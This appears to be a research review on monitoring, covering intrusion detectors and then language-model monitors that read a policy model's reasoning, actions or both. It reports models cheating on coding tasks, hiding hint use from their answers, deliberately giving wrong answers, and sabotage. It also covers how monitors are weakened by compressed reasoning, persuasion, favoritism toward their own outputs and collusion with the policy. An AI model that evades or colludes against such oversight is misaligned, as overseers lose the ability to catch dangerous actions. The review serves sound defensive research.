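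The scoring was also fairly lenient. A detector got credit for finding an attack if it flagged at least one part of it, and scored higher if it did so with few false alarms. This makes sense for raising an alarm, but not for working out everything an intruder did. The main comparison also used each detector's best run. Bilot and colleagues warn in the *USENIX Security ’25 Artifact Appendix* to their paper that retraining the same system can give significantly different results.

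Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, tested an even simpler detector that uses no machine learning. It lists every program name and path in the training data and flags any program that isn't on the list. They compared it with Velox, two other existing detectors and a more elaborate one of their own, Theseus, on four of the DARPA datasets. At thresholds set in advance, the list had the best balance of precision and recall on all four.

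It was still a poor detector. Only 18% of its alarms were real on Theia, the dataset where it achieved its best balance, and only 0.3% on the worst dataset. It would also miss an intruder who used only programs already on the machine. Guerra and colleagues included it to show that these datasets can reveal little about more sophisticated detectors, since a rule that looks only for new names did so well on them.

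Theseus did better than the other learned detectors only on the Theia dataset, where its average precision was 0.55, compared with 0.09 for the next best. Theia's records are also the most complete, with 87% of the relevant names, paths and addresses filled in, compared with 24% to 53% in the other datasets. In FiveDirections, one of those others, only 3% of programs have a recorded command line. The datasets also differ in other ways, such as the attacks they contain, so Guerra and colleagues couldn't attribute the gain to completeness alone. But the result fits the idea that a detector can use rich context only if someone has recorded it properly.

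Giving Theseus counts of how many links each program, file and connection had in the graph cut its average precision on Theia from 0.55 to 0.31. On the three datasets with poorer records, the counts improved precision, most clearly on Cadets, where it rose from 0.09 to 0.22. The counts therefore partly substituted for good descriptions of the programs when the detector lacked them, but lowered precision when it already had them. A designer would have needed to know what else the logs contained to decide whether to include the counts.

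### Detectors outside the laboratory

The classic explanation of why good laboratory results may not carry over to working networks is much older than these experiments. Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions despite many years of research. Sommer and Paxson argued that finding attacks is fundamentally different from the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded. Sommer and Paxson identified five difficulties:

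- **Finding outliers.** Learning algorithms are better at recognizing things similar to their training examples than at recognizing something new.
- **The cost of errors.** A bad product recommendation costs a shop very little, whereas a missed intrusion can be a disaster and each false alarm takes up an expert's time.
- **The semantic gap.** A detector can report that activity is unusual, but the operator needs to know whether it is harmful.
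- **The variety of traffic.** Ordinary network activity changes so much from hour to hour and from place to place that it is hard to define what is normal.
- **Evaluation.** Companies seldom release real traffic, because it contains private information, so researchers have little realistic data for testing.

They advised giving a detector a narrow job and understanding why its features should reveal the attacks it is meant to catch. That favors a small, deliberately chosen set of signals for each type of attack, but it doesn't rule out running several such detectors on different data.

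Later research has confirmed the problem of variety in particular. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest trained and tested on the same dataset had an accuracy of 95.08% on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on ToN-IoT. Its accuracy fell below 40% when it was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026) describes earlier work in which four classifiers had near-perfect accuracy on one company-network dataset but did no better than chance on others.

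It isn't clear whether detectors with fewer features would transfer better to other networks. A large set contains more accidental clues for a classifier to learn, such as the time-to-live counter. But a small set chosen on one network may be mostly those clues, as the features selected in *SDNGuardStack* suggest. Either way, a score of 99% on the network that supplied the training data is weak evidence of how well a detector will do elsewhere.

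Detectors of program activity have similar trouble. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, using data from two security services at a large technology company that cover about 5,000 Windows users and 10,000 Linux users. The detectors' average AUROC was 0.87 when they were trained and tested on the same isolated Windows machine, but 0.60 when they were trained on a real user's Windows machine. The real user had downloaded files and made network connections, as the attacker did, so the attack looked less unusual.

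Training the detectors on a Linux machine and testing them on the Windows one reduced the average to 0.49, which is no better than guessing. Surprisingly, detectors tested on the Linux machine averaged 0.64 after training on the Windows machine but 0.51 after training on the Linux machine itself. Xiao and colleagues think this was because the Windows data was more varied and balanced, so some detectors learned more about what harmless activity looks like.

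The researchers then tested the detectors on two real attacks. The first used more than 2,000 of the company's cloud machines to mine cryptocurrency. In the second, an intruder had been stealing information since before anyone installed a detector, so the training data already contained the intruder's activity. Average AUROC was 0.61 on the first attack and 0.57 on the second. These figures may not be typical of real attacks, because the researchers found both cases by examining alerts from a detector based on hand-written rules and would have missed any attack those rules didn't flag.

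Nodlink did much better than the other detectors, with an AUROC of 0.92 on the first attack and 0.94 on the second. It looks for unusual text in the descriptions of programs, including their command lines. The miners had encoded their commands to disguise them, but the encoded text was unusual enough for Nodlink to detect. This supports the DARPA experiments' finding that names and command lines are among the most valuable data a detector can read.

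Names, commands and addresses also cause many of Nodlink's mistakes. At its normal threshold, Nodlink caught 86% of the malicious items in the mining attack but also flagged 18.5% of the harmless ones, producing nearly 40,000 false positives in one day's logs from one machine. On another machine, where new file names and commands appeared every day, three of the five detectors flagged more than 23% of harmless activity during a week without any attack. Most of Nodlink's false positives there came from changes in names, commands and addresses.

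The DARPA recordings could not have prepared a detector for how much new activity it can meet on a real machine. In over 96% of the programs in one set of those recordings, less than a fifth of the activity was new compared with the training period. On a real machine that Xiao and colleagues examined, this was true of only about 65% of programs, and in about 20% of programs all the activity was new.

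Xiao and colleagues suggest that a language model might use the same text more intelligently. In their example, a model decoded the miners' disguised commands, worked out what they did and recognized a known mining script. It could do this without first learning what was normal on that machine, which would avoid much of the transfer problem. But the example covers only one attack and doesn't show how often such a model would flag an administrator's legitimate but unfamiliar command.

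## Experiments on monitors that read a language model's reasoning, actions or both

A monitor built from a language model can work without first learning what is normal on each machine. Its designers give it instructions and a record of what the policy did, and it replies with a judgment. They still have to choose what the record includes. When the policy is also a language model, the record can include its chain of thought, its actions and answers, or both.

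Experiments mostly support letting monitors read a model's chain of thought. A monitor that reads only the reasoning usually does better than one that reads only actions and answers, often by a lot. But much of this evidence comes from tests of whether a monitor can tell why a model chose an answer, not whether it can catch a dangerous action. The newest models also write down less of their reasoning than earlier ones did.

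### OpenAI's comparison

The broadest comparison is *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study that OpenAI researchers released in December 2025. OpenAI's summary, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict something of interest about a model's behavior, such as whether the model cheated. This depends on both systems, because the model has to write down the evidence and the monitor has to be able to understand it.

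The study used 13 evaluations with 24 task environments between them. They are of three types:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the question and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, the experimenters might add a remark that a professor favors answer A.
- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible routes to the solution, such as a math problem that requires a certain theorem. Experts list the routes in advance, and the monitor has to detect which one the model took.
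- **Outcome-property tests** concern behavior that the experimenters can identify from the result, such as cheating on a programming task. The monitor has to predict it from the reasoning or the actions.

The researchers compared monitors that saw only the reasoning, only the actions and answers, or everything. In almost every setting, reading the reasoning was substantially more effective than reading the actions and answers. The monitor that saw everything did best overall. Baker and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had similarly reported in March 2025 that when a model learned to cheat on programming tasks, a monitor that could read its reasoning caught far more of the cheating than one that saw only its actions.

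Models that reasoned at greater length were easier to monitor. Most leading models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable, but scores were very low on a test of whether a monitor could recognize reasoning about how to please the user.

The researchers also varied how much the monitor could think before giving its judgment. For monitors of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, extra thinking improved the results faster if the monitor could read the chain of thought. This suggests that the chain of thought contains evidence that takes some work to extract, while a monitor that sees only actions runs out of useful evidence sooner.

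Follow-up questions can also give a monitor more evidence. In a preliminary experiment, after models had answered, the researchers asked them questions such as whether they had used a hint. This generally made the models easier to monitor, but helped less if the monitor saw only the follow-up answer and not the new reasoning behind it. An operator could ask such questions only about suspicious cases, which would take less computation than collecting extra reasoning every time.

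### How the score works

The tests score a monitor by multiplying its recall, $R$, by the share of harmless cases that it lets through:

$$\text{score} = R(1-F),$$

where $F$ is the false positive rate. Suppose that a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. A monitor that flags 80 of the first group and 10 of the second scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Flagging half of the cases at random gives 0.25, which is the most that guessing can achieve.

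Two monitors with the same score can differ greatly in the share of their alarms that are real. A monitor with a recall of 73% and a false positive rate of 1% would also score 0.72. If one run in a thousand involved cheating, about 7% of its alarms would be real, compared with 0.8% for the first monitor. The researchers didn't tune the monitors' thresholds on ordinary traffic, so the scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator would face. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so another company's monitors might gain more or less from reading the reasoning.

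Recall is harder to define for the intervention tests, because a model that picks answer A after a professor recommends it might have picked A anyway. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, set out a calculation that handles this. In a simple case, it works as follows:

1. The experimenters run the question many times with the hint and many times without it. Suppose the model picks A in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The hint's total effect is 60 percentage points.
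2. At least 60/80, or 75%, of the A answers given with the hint must then be due to the hint.
3. If the monitor attributes 60% of those answers to the hint, its recall is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. If it attributes 75% or more, it gets full marks.

The monitor doesn't have to identify the right 75%, because nobody knows which individual answers the hint changed.

### Explaining an answer and catching misbehavior

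Some of these tests favor monitors that read reasoning almost by design. If a model answers "A" because of a professor's remark, the visible answer may be a single letter, and no monitor could work out the reason from that. Such a test shows that the reasoning contains information the answer lacks, but not that a monitor needs the reasoning to catch an agent deleting a database, where the command itself is strong evidence.

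Wang and colleagues' experiments have the same limitation. They tested small open models, and a monitor of actions alone did far worse than one that read the reasoning or everything. But all eight of their tasks concerned whether a model revealed that it had relied on a cue or condition in the question. (Their description of what the action monitor saw is also inconsistent.)

In August 2026, outside researchers who tried to reuse OpenAI's tests objected that only the outcome-property tests measure how well a monitor detects misbehavior, while the other two types measure how well a model explains itself. Process tests can't produce a false positive rate because they count only runs in which the model solved the problem. If the model failed, nobody can tell whether it tried one of the listed routes.

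The same critics found that few questions were usable, because an intervention test can include a question only if the hint reliably changes the model's answer. In hint tests on three small open models, an average of 16% to 24% of the questions qualified in two of the question sets, and only 3% to 5% in a third. Of the 500 questions in that third set, two to six qualified every time the critics resampled the answers. Different questions also qualify for different models, so a difference between two models' results may partly reflect which questions were included.

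*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had given a good reason in April for filtering strictly. The original study kept every question for which the hinted answer was more common with the hint than without it. With 30 runs of each version, luck alone makes about half of the useless hints look effective. The revised method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the hint had a real effect and calculates the score from the other 40%. If fewer than 10% of the questions qualify, it doesn't report a score.

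This change removed a misleading result from the original study. On a test of whether models deliberately gave wrong answers, monitorability had seemed to fall late in training. Guan and colleagues found that by then the model rarely gave wrong answers on purpose, and that many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes. The monitor was being marked down for not flagging these mistakes as deliberate.

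In the outcome-property tests, the experimenters' labels can be wrong. In one test, the model gets programming tasks with limits on length or running time that are meant to be impossible to meet, so any solution that passes the checks counts as cheating. The experimenters set each limit by requiring a solution many times shorter or faster than a known one. But known solutions are often much longer than the shortest possible. For one problem with a known solution of 1,317 characters, the limit was 96, and a model wrote a valid solution in 93. When the critics counted only clear cases of cheating, scores on the length-limited tasks rose by about 17 percentage points.

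Mistakes like this would probably lower the scores of all the monitors, so they don't explain why reading the reasoning worked so much better. But they make the size of the advantage uncertain for the behavior operators care about most.

### What the answers leave out

Many operators can see only a model's final answers. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much evidence they miss. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints of six kinds, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Young then searched the reasoning and the answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "leaked".

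In 5,820 of these cases, or 55.4%, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. The opposite happened in only 48. A monitor that looked for mentions of the hint would therefore gain much more from adding the reasoning to the answer than from adding the answer to the reasoning.

| Text searched | Cases in which it mentioned the hint | Share of all 10,506 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3,450 | 32.8% |
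| Reasoning only | 9,222 | 87.8% |
| Both | 9,270 | 88.2% |

The answer added almost nothing when the monitor already had the reasoning. With only the answer, the monitor missed 63% of the cases in which the reasoning mentioned the hint. In 11.8% of all cases, neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned the hint, so the monitor would have missed these even with both.

The results depended heavily on the model. The hint appeared only in the reasoning in 94.7% of cases for Step-3.5-Flash but 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers. Models were most open about following a professor, which they mentioned in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases. They were less open about using information they shouldn't have had, which they mentioned only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases.

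Young suggests that training may cause this. A model rewarded only for its final answer may learn to leave out of the answer anything that would look suspicious, while still using that information in its reasoning. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis.

The figures probably exaggerate how well a real monitor of reasoning would do. Young searched for words from lists instead of using a monitor model. The lists included common words such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which could easily appear by chance in reasoning thousands of words long. The search could also miss a mention that used different words. In related work, Young found that the choice of method alone can change such measurements by up to 30 percentage points. Because the analysis covers only cases where the model followed the hint, it gives no false positive rate.

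Even so, this is good evidence that an answer can be a poor substitute for the reasoning when a monitor needs to know what influenced the model. But a multiple-choice answer contains much less evidence than a coding agent's actions, so the result doesn't help much in estimating what a monitor would miss if it read only a full record of commands.

### Reasoning is becoming a weaker signal

A monitor can read only what the model it watches writes down, and what models write down is changing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the card's definitions of the three monitors it used. All three saw the model's inputs. One also saw the reasoning, another saw the actions, their results and the model's outputs, and the third saw the reasoning, the actions and their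 results. OpenAI uses the third kind to monitor Astra in practice.

In tests that didn't encourage the model to hide anything, Astra's reasoning was less useful to a monitor than Sol's, but its actions were more useful. The monitor that saw both generally did worse with Astra than with Sol, so the better evidence from Astra's actions didn't fully make up for the weaker evidence from its reasoning.

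OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative reasoning. When Astra's reasoning was longer, it was nearly as useful as Sol's in most tests, but it remained less useful in a few, including one about destructive actions. In two other tests, Astra's final answers more often mentioned that a hint had influenced them, the kind of disclosure that Young found missing from many models.

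If an operator had chosen a reasoning-only monitor because of the 2025 results, the same monitor would have become less effective when the operator switched from Sol to Astra. The best signals for monitoring one policy may not be the best for the next, just as the image classifiers' features depended on their training.

A more capable model may not need to write out as much of its reasoning. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well Astra solved math competition problems without written reasoning. AISI estimated its *time horizon*, the length of problem that a model solves half the time, at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra's estimate may be too high because some of the problems might have been in its training data, but even a much smaller increase would mean that a model could do more work without leaving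 a written record.

The reasoning that a model does write can also be hard to follow. Guan and colleagues point out that monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing or the monitor can't understand it. But a model doesn't have to write down every step. If it skips an easy multiplication in a long calculation, a monitor that can supply the result can still follow. AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable but more compressed than that of earlier models, with more unclear phrases. Some of these would probably make sense to a monitor with more context.

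Outside operators have a further problem, because they may receive only summaries of the reasoning. In AISI's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from some long records of simulated cybersecurity work, so a monitor that depended on them would often have had nothing to read.

OpenAI's 2025 study had already found that a model's size affects how easy it is to monitor. The researchers trained a series of models, using up to about 100 times as much computing power for some as for others, then compared models of equal ability. Larger models do more computation per word, which leaves more room for reasoning that never appears in the text. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often nearly match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra cost of using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". Each model was trained only once, so some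 of the differences may have been due to chance.

Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports later OpenAI experiments that used two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model can reason without writing anything down, and how well it can control what appears in its chain of thought. Models became better at reasoning without writing as they improved at predicting text in their initial training, and also with some changes to their design. Further training by trial and error, or on text written by other models, could increase their control over the chain of thought. Pachocki concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable, although both measures are imperfect.

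Others have since reported similar trends. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models that predict text better in their initial training can later do more without written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening in AISI's pre-release tests.

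It is less clear how a model's design affects monitoring. Wang and colleagues studied looped models, which pass each piece of text through the same layers several times and so do more computation without writing more. On some tasks, extra loops made the reasoning less informative when the model was told not to reveal a cue. But looped models as a group were not clearly harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

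It is hard to say how fast reasoning will lose its value to monitors. A model that can solve a problem without writing anything may still write something useful, and in 2025 OpenAI found little loss of monitorability over two large training runs. The company tries to avoid putting strong pressure on the reasoning in training, since this could teach a model to write less revealing text. But an operator who expects the decline to continue has good reason to collect actions and machine logs now, even if they add little to what the reasoning of current models reveals. Comparing these records with the reasoning could also help show when the reasoning has stopped being informative.

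### What long or distracting text does to a monitor

Research presented in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found that monitors shown less of an agent's record often detected more, even if each signal can reveal something that the others miss. Unlike an ideal monitor, a language model doesn't reliably ignore useless information.

In *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024), Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg asked language models questions that required combining two facts, then added other text around the facts without changing the task. Average accuracy fell from 92% to 68% when the input reached about 3,000 tokens, or roughly 2,000 words, far less than the models could accept. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a long text and often overlooked it in the middle.

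Irrelevant content can distract a model even when the text is short. In 2023 Shi and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems, and the models they tested made many more mistakes. A failed command or an alarming file name may distract a monitor in the same way, even if it has nothing to do with whether the agent's work was authorized.

The models in these experiments are old, and current ones are much better at using long texts, so the exact losses shouldn't be applied to a monitor built today. But recent monitors still show signs of trouble with long texts. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI examined a test of whether an agent obtained consent before acting. Sol scored lower than Astra mainly because the monitor missed two cases. Sol's long reasoning had confused the monitor about points such as whether approval came before or after the code ran. On the programming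 tasks with impossible limits, the monitor raised false alarms when Sol's reasoning described steps that looked like cheating but weren't.

This is probably consistent with the finding that models are easier to monitor when they reason at greater length, because the extra text is of a different kind. A model that spends longer on a decision has more opportunities to reveal why it made that decision. Five hundred lines of routine output from a software installer make the record longer but usually reveal nothing about the agent's intentions. The same lines could matter if a malicious program had replaced the installer, so it is hard to decide in advance what to leave out.

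One solution is to keep the full record but split it among several monitors. Each monitor then has less to read and is less likely to miss a clue in the middle. But each added monitor is another source of false alarms, and one that sees only part of the record can miss an attack that is visible only in the whole, like the backdoor in the AgentSight example.

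## Whether a monitor that sees less is harder to mislead

Apart from saving a monitor some reading, designers may hold signals back because they fear that some will influence the monitor instead of informing it. Usually they are thinking of the policy's own words. The fear covers three separate dangers:

- **Persuasion.** The monitor reads an explanation or a detail that has no bearing on whether an action was safe, and changes its judgment anyway. For example, a coding agent's reasoning might describe a risky deletion as routine cleanup.
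- **Favoritism.** The monitor is more lenient toward its own output, or the output of a similar model, although nothing in the record argues for leniency.
- **Collusion.** The monitor and the policy act together against the people who rely on the monitor.

Withholding signals is a reasonable defense against persuasion, a partial one against favoritism and a poor one against collusion. Even with an incorruptible monitor, the policy's behavior can change because of what the monitor sees, which is a separate problem.

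### Forensic examiners and irrelevant details

The classic experiments on persuasion by irrelevant information tested people. A fingerprint examiner who compares a crime-scene print with a suspect's does much the same job as a monitor, and often knows far more about the case than the comparison requires.

In *Why Experts Make Errors* (2006), Dror and Charlton gave six fingerprint examiners eight pairs of prints each, all of which the same examiner had already judged in real cases. Half the pairs came with a misleading story. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments, only about four of 24, when told that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Examiners also change their minds without any story. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint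 Examiners* (2012), a larger test by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, examiners failed to repeat about 10% of their matches and exclusions when they saw the same prints months later.

A stronger story had a larger effect in another 2006 experiment by Dror and colleagues. They told each of five examiners that a pair of prints came from a notorious FBI mistake, in which the bureau wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings. The pair was actually one that the same examiner had previously called a match. Three of the five now said that the prints didn't match, and a fourth couldn't decide.

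DNA analysis is open to the same influence. Two analysts concluded that a suspect's DNA could be in a mixed sample from a rape case. They knew that another suspect had accepted a plea bargain and would testify against the others. Dror and Hampikian (2011) gave the same data to 17 analysts who knew nothing about the case. Only one agreed, while 12 excluded the suspect and four called the sample inconclusive. However, this compares 17 people with only two, and laboratories also differ in how they interpret mixtures.

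*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025) cites a review that counted 29 studies, across 14 forensic disciplines, in which expectations influenced examiners. But the paper describes the research as still in its infancy and notes that the effect depends on the examiner's expertise and on how ambiguous the evidence is. The experiments show convincingly that irrelevant details can change expert judgments, but they are much less useful for estimating how often this happens in ordinary casework.

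### Which details count as irrelevant

Forensic scientists have a precise definition of irrelevance, which *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* (2023) sets out. Let $E$ be the patterns the examiner observes, $H$ the hypothesis that two prints have the same source, and $A$ the alternative that they don't. A contextual detail $C$ is irrelevant to the examiner's task if

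$$P(E \mid H, C) = P(E \mid H) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E \mid A, C) = P(E \mid A).$$

Knowing that a fingerprint came from a curved surface is relevant, because the curve may have distorted it. So is knowing that police collected a suspect's shoe six months after someone left a shoeprint at the scene, because the sole would have worn down. Like the room's temperature in the earlier example of the hidden program, these details explain harmless variation in the evidence. A confession makes $H$ more likely before anyone looks at the fingerprint, but it doesn't explain anything about the ridges.

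That distinction matters because of how evidence combines:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(A \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid A)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(A)}.$$

The examiner's job is to estimate the first fraction on the right, and a jury supplies the second from the rest of the case. If the confession also influences the examiner, the jury counts it twice. Suppose the initial odds against a suspect are 100 to 1, a confession is 50 times as likely from a guilty person as from an innocent one, and the fingerprint evidence is ten times as likely if the suspect left the print as if someone else did. Together these make the odds 5 to 1 in favor of guilt, or a probability of 83%. If the examiner has heard about the confession and therefore reports the fingerprint evidence as 100 times as likely, the probability rises to 98% without any new evidence.

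*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) describes a mathematical model by the psychologist Bill Thompson that tests whether context makes forensic examiners' decisions more accurate, as some researchers argue. In the model, irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. Even small changes in how much evidence examiners required had large effects.

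Both sides can be right, because they have different uses of the monitor in mind. If the monitor's verdict alone decides whether an action goes ahead, the monitor should use all the evidence about how likely the action is to be dangerous. A command an agent issues just after reading a suspicious web page deserves more suspicion, even though the page doesn't change what the command does. But if someone will combine the monitor's verdict with other evidence, the monitor should judge only its own part of the evidence.

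The second case is the usual one when an operator runs several monitors. *Camera footage and identification testimony undermine the availability of exculpatory alibi evidence* (2023) describes how shared context can compromise supposedly separate evidence. Eyewitnesses who heard that a suspect had confessed often changed whom they picked from a lineup, and people who had supported an innocent suspect's alibi withdrew their support. Similarly, a second monitor that reads the first one's verdict may repeat it, so its alarm would add little evidence.

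### Judging the bare evidence first

Forensic scientists don't usually respond to this problem by hiding everything except the evidence. Their main proposal is *linear sequential unmasking*, which controls the order in which an examiner learns things. For a fingerprint comparison, it works roughly like this:

1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene without seeing the suspect's, and records its distinctive features.
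2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two.
3. The procedure limits how far the examiner may revise the original description, and the examiner has to document any change.

The first step prevents circular reasoning, in which an examiner finds features in a smudged print because the suspect's print has them. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) reports that the FBI's laboratory emphasized this kind of order more partly because investigators had found circular reasoning in the Mayfield case. The examiner needs the suspect's print to make the comparison, so a detail can be both necessary and misleading.

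An expanded version covers other kinds of expert judgment. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024), experts should see only information relevant to their task, starting with whatever is most objective, most relevant and least likely to bias them. A pathologist would examine the body before hearing other information about the death. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* (2022) mentions another remedy, the evidence lineup, in which the examiner picks the matching sample from a set that includes decoys. The evidence for these procedures comes much more from experiments that demonstrate the bias than from trials of the procedures.

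An AI monitor could follow the same order. It would score the commands and machine logs first, then read the agent's reasoning and score again, and the operator would keep both scores. A large drop in suspicion after the monitor reads the reasoning would be worth investigating. Keeping the two parts of the record separate is easier with software than with people, because an operator can give each part to a different copy of a model, and neither copy would have access to what the other had read.

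Arnav and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence in *CoT Red-Handed* that a monitor that sees less can be harder to mislead. Seeing a policy's reasoning helped monitors catch subtle sabotage but sometimes led them not to flag obvious sabotage. Scoring reasoning and actions separately worked better than using either alone. This suggests that a designer who worries about persuasion should first try scoring them separately, since removing the reasoning would also make subtle sabotage harder to catch. Anthropic takes the stricter approach with one of its monitors, which never sees the agent's own text.

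OpenAI's tests in the previous section are also evidence against the idea that reasoning generally misleads a monitor, because the monitor that read everything did best overall. But those tests mostly measured models with no particular reason to persuade anyone, so they are weak evidence about a model whose reasoning argues for its actions.

### Leniency toward similar models

Researchers have studied favoritism mainly in language models that grade text. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng asked models to compare summaries of news articles. GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those written by two other models and by people. Models trained to recognize their own writing better also came to prefer it more strongly.

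A model may prefer its own answers because it is biased towards them or because they are better. Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with checkable answers in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming. Much of the stronger models' preference for their own answers was justified. But when a model had answered incorrectly, harmful favoritism remained, and it was more pronounced in stronger models. Letting the judge reason at length before giving a verdict reduced this favoritism.

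A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but a copy of it is an especially poor choice for catching the ones it does make. The favoritism may extend beyond exact copies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose pattern of mistakes resembled their own.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant experiment because it tested models judging the safety and correctness of actions. The researchers showed a model the same action either as something the model had just done earlier in the conversation or as something a user had pasted into a new conversation. On four sets of coding and tool-use tasks, the models more often failed to report risky or incorrect actions when the actions appeared as their own. Telling a model that it had produced the action did not have this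 effect by itself.

Withholding something does help in this case. A monitor should start from a fresh conversation that leaves out the exchange in which the policy chose the action, or at least doesn't present that exchange as the monitor's own. This changes how the operator presents the record and needn't remove any evidence from it. Removing the policy's prose might also help by hiding the style that lets a model recognize its own writing. But Goel and colleagues' result suggests that some favoritism comes from misconceptions the monitor shares with the policy, and the monitor will have those no matter how little it sees.

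### Supervisors who collude

Economists have studied collusion between supervisors and the people they supervise since long before AI monitors were a concern. The standard model comes from Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985), in which an owner hires both a worker and a supervisor. In his example, the worker makes parts, and the supervisor is an engineer who inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. The owner can see only that the parts arrived.

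1. If the owner can see every payment between the other two, the problem is easy. The owner pays the engineer a fixed wage, so the engineer gains nothing by lying and the owner learns everything the engineer knows. The worker's pay can then depend on the number of faulty parts.
2. Now suppose that the worker can do the engineer favors that the owner can't see. A report of faulty parts costs the worker money, so both can gain if the engineer reports fewer faults and the worker returns part of the benefit as a favor.
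3. The engineer therefore always reports as few faults as possible. The owner learns nothing from these reports and might as well not have hired an engineer.

Changing the size of the sample the engineer inspects would not help, but giving the owner another source of information would. Tirole points out that if the owner can observe some result that is correlated with quality, the engineer's pay can depend on that result, and the engineer again has a reason to be strict. In a real factory, this might be the number of parts that customers return. The theory therefore favors countering collusion by giving the people in charge an additional signal that neither the supervisor nor the worker controls.

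The favors are rarely money, which would be too easy to prove. Tirole's examples include workers who keep the peace in a foreman's workshop and defense contractors who later hire the officials they dealt with. These arrangements depend on trust, so they get easier to maintain as a relationship lengthens. Tirole used this to explain why organizations move supervisors between jobs, why journals keep referees anonymous, and why companies pay outside consultants even though their own employees have more access to information. The theory can also explain rules that leave a supervisor no discretion, since nobody gains by doing favors for someone who can't return them.

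The consultants are independent because they will soon leave, which is also why they know less. Their example therefore isn't evidence that seeing less makes a supervisor more honest. Withholding information from a permanent supervisor would reduce what they know without making them more independent.

*Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes collusion in which the supervisor misreports what an inspection found from collusion in which the supervisor agrees in advance not to inspect. A minimal-information monitor can't agree to ignore a log it never receives, but either way the monitor doesn't check the log for the people who rely on it.

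It isn't clear how much of this theory applies to AI. A monitor model earns no wage, and in many systems it starts each case with no memory of the last, so the favors and long relationships that sustain collusion in Tirole's account are mostly absent. But two copies of the same model might share an aim and so collude without needing to exchange anything.

There is very little direct evidence either way. Researchers have gotten models to cooperate against an overseer in artificial settings, usually by instructing them to or giving them a strong reason to. This shows that such cooperation is possible, but not how often it would happen unprompted. OpenAI has said that it found no real cases of scheming or sabotage when monitoring coding agents inside the company. That is mildly reassuring, although a monitor that successfully colluded with the policy it watched wouldn't raise an alarm.

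### Using several monitors

When OpenAI described that monitoring, its main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most powerful model. Critics asked what would stop it from covering for another copy of itself. An OpenAI researcher who works on the system agreed that the company needs to watch for collusion and measure it, and said that OpenAI checks every run several times with different monitors, including older models. The company still relies mainly on its strongest models, partly because the misbehavior it sees most often is a model trying too hard to complete the task, and catching that requires a capable monitor more than an independent one.

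How much several monitors help depends on whether they miss the same things. Suppose that each of three monitors misses 20% of dangerous actions.

- If the misses are independent, all three miss the same action only 0.8% of the time.
- If half of each monitor's misses come from a blind spot that all three share, the figure is about 10%.

The drawback in both cases is more false alarms. If each of the three had a false positive rate of 1% and their errors were independent, at least one would flag about 3% of harmless actions.

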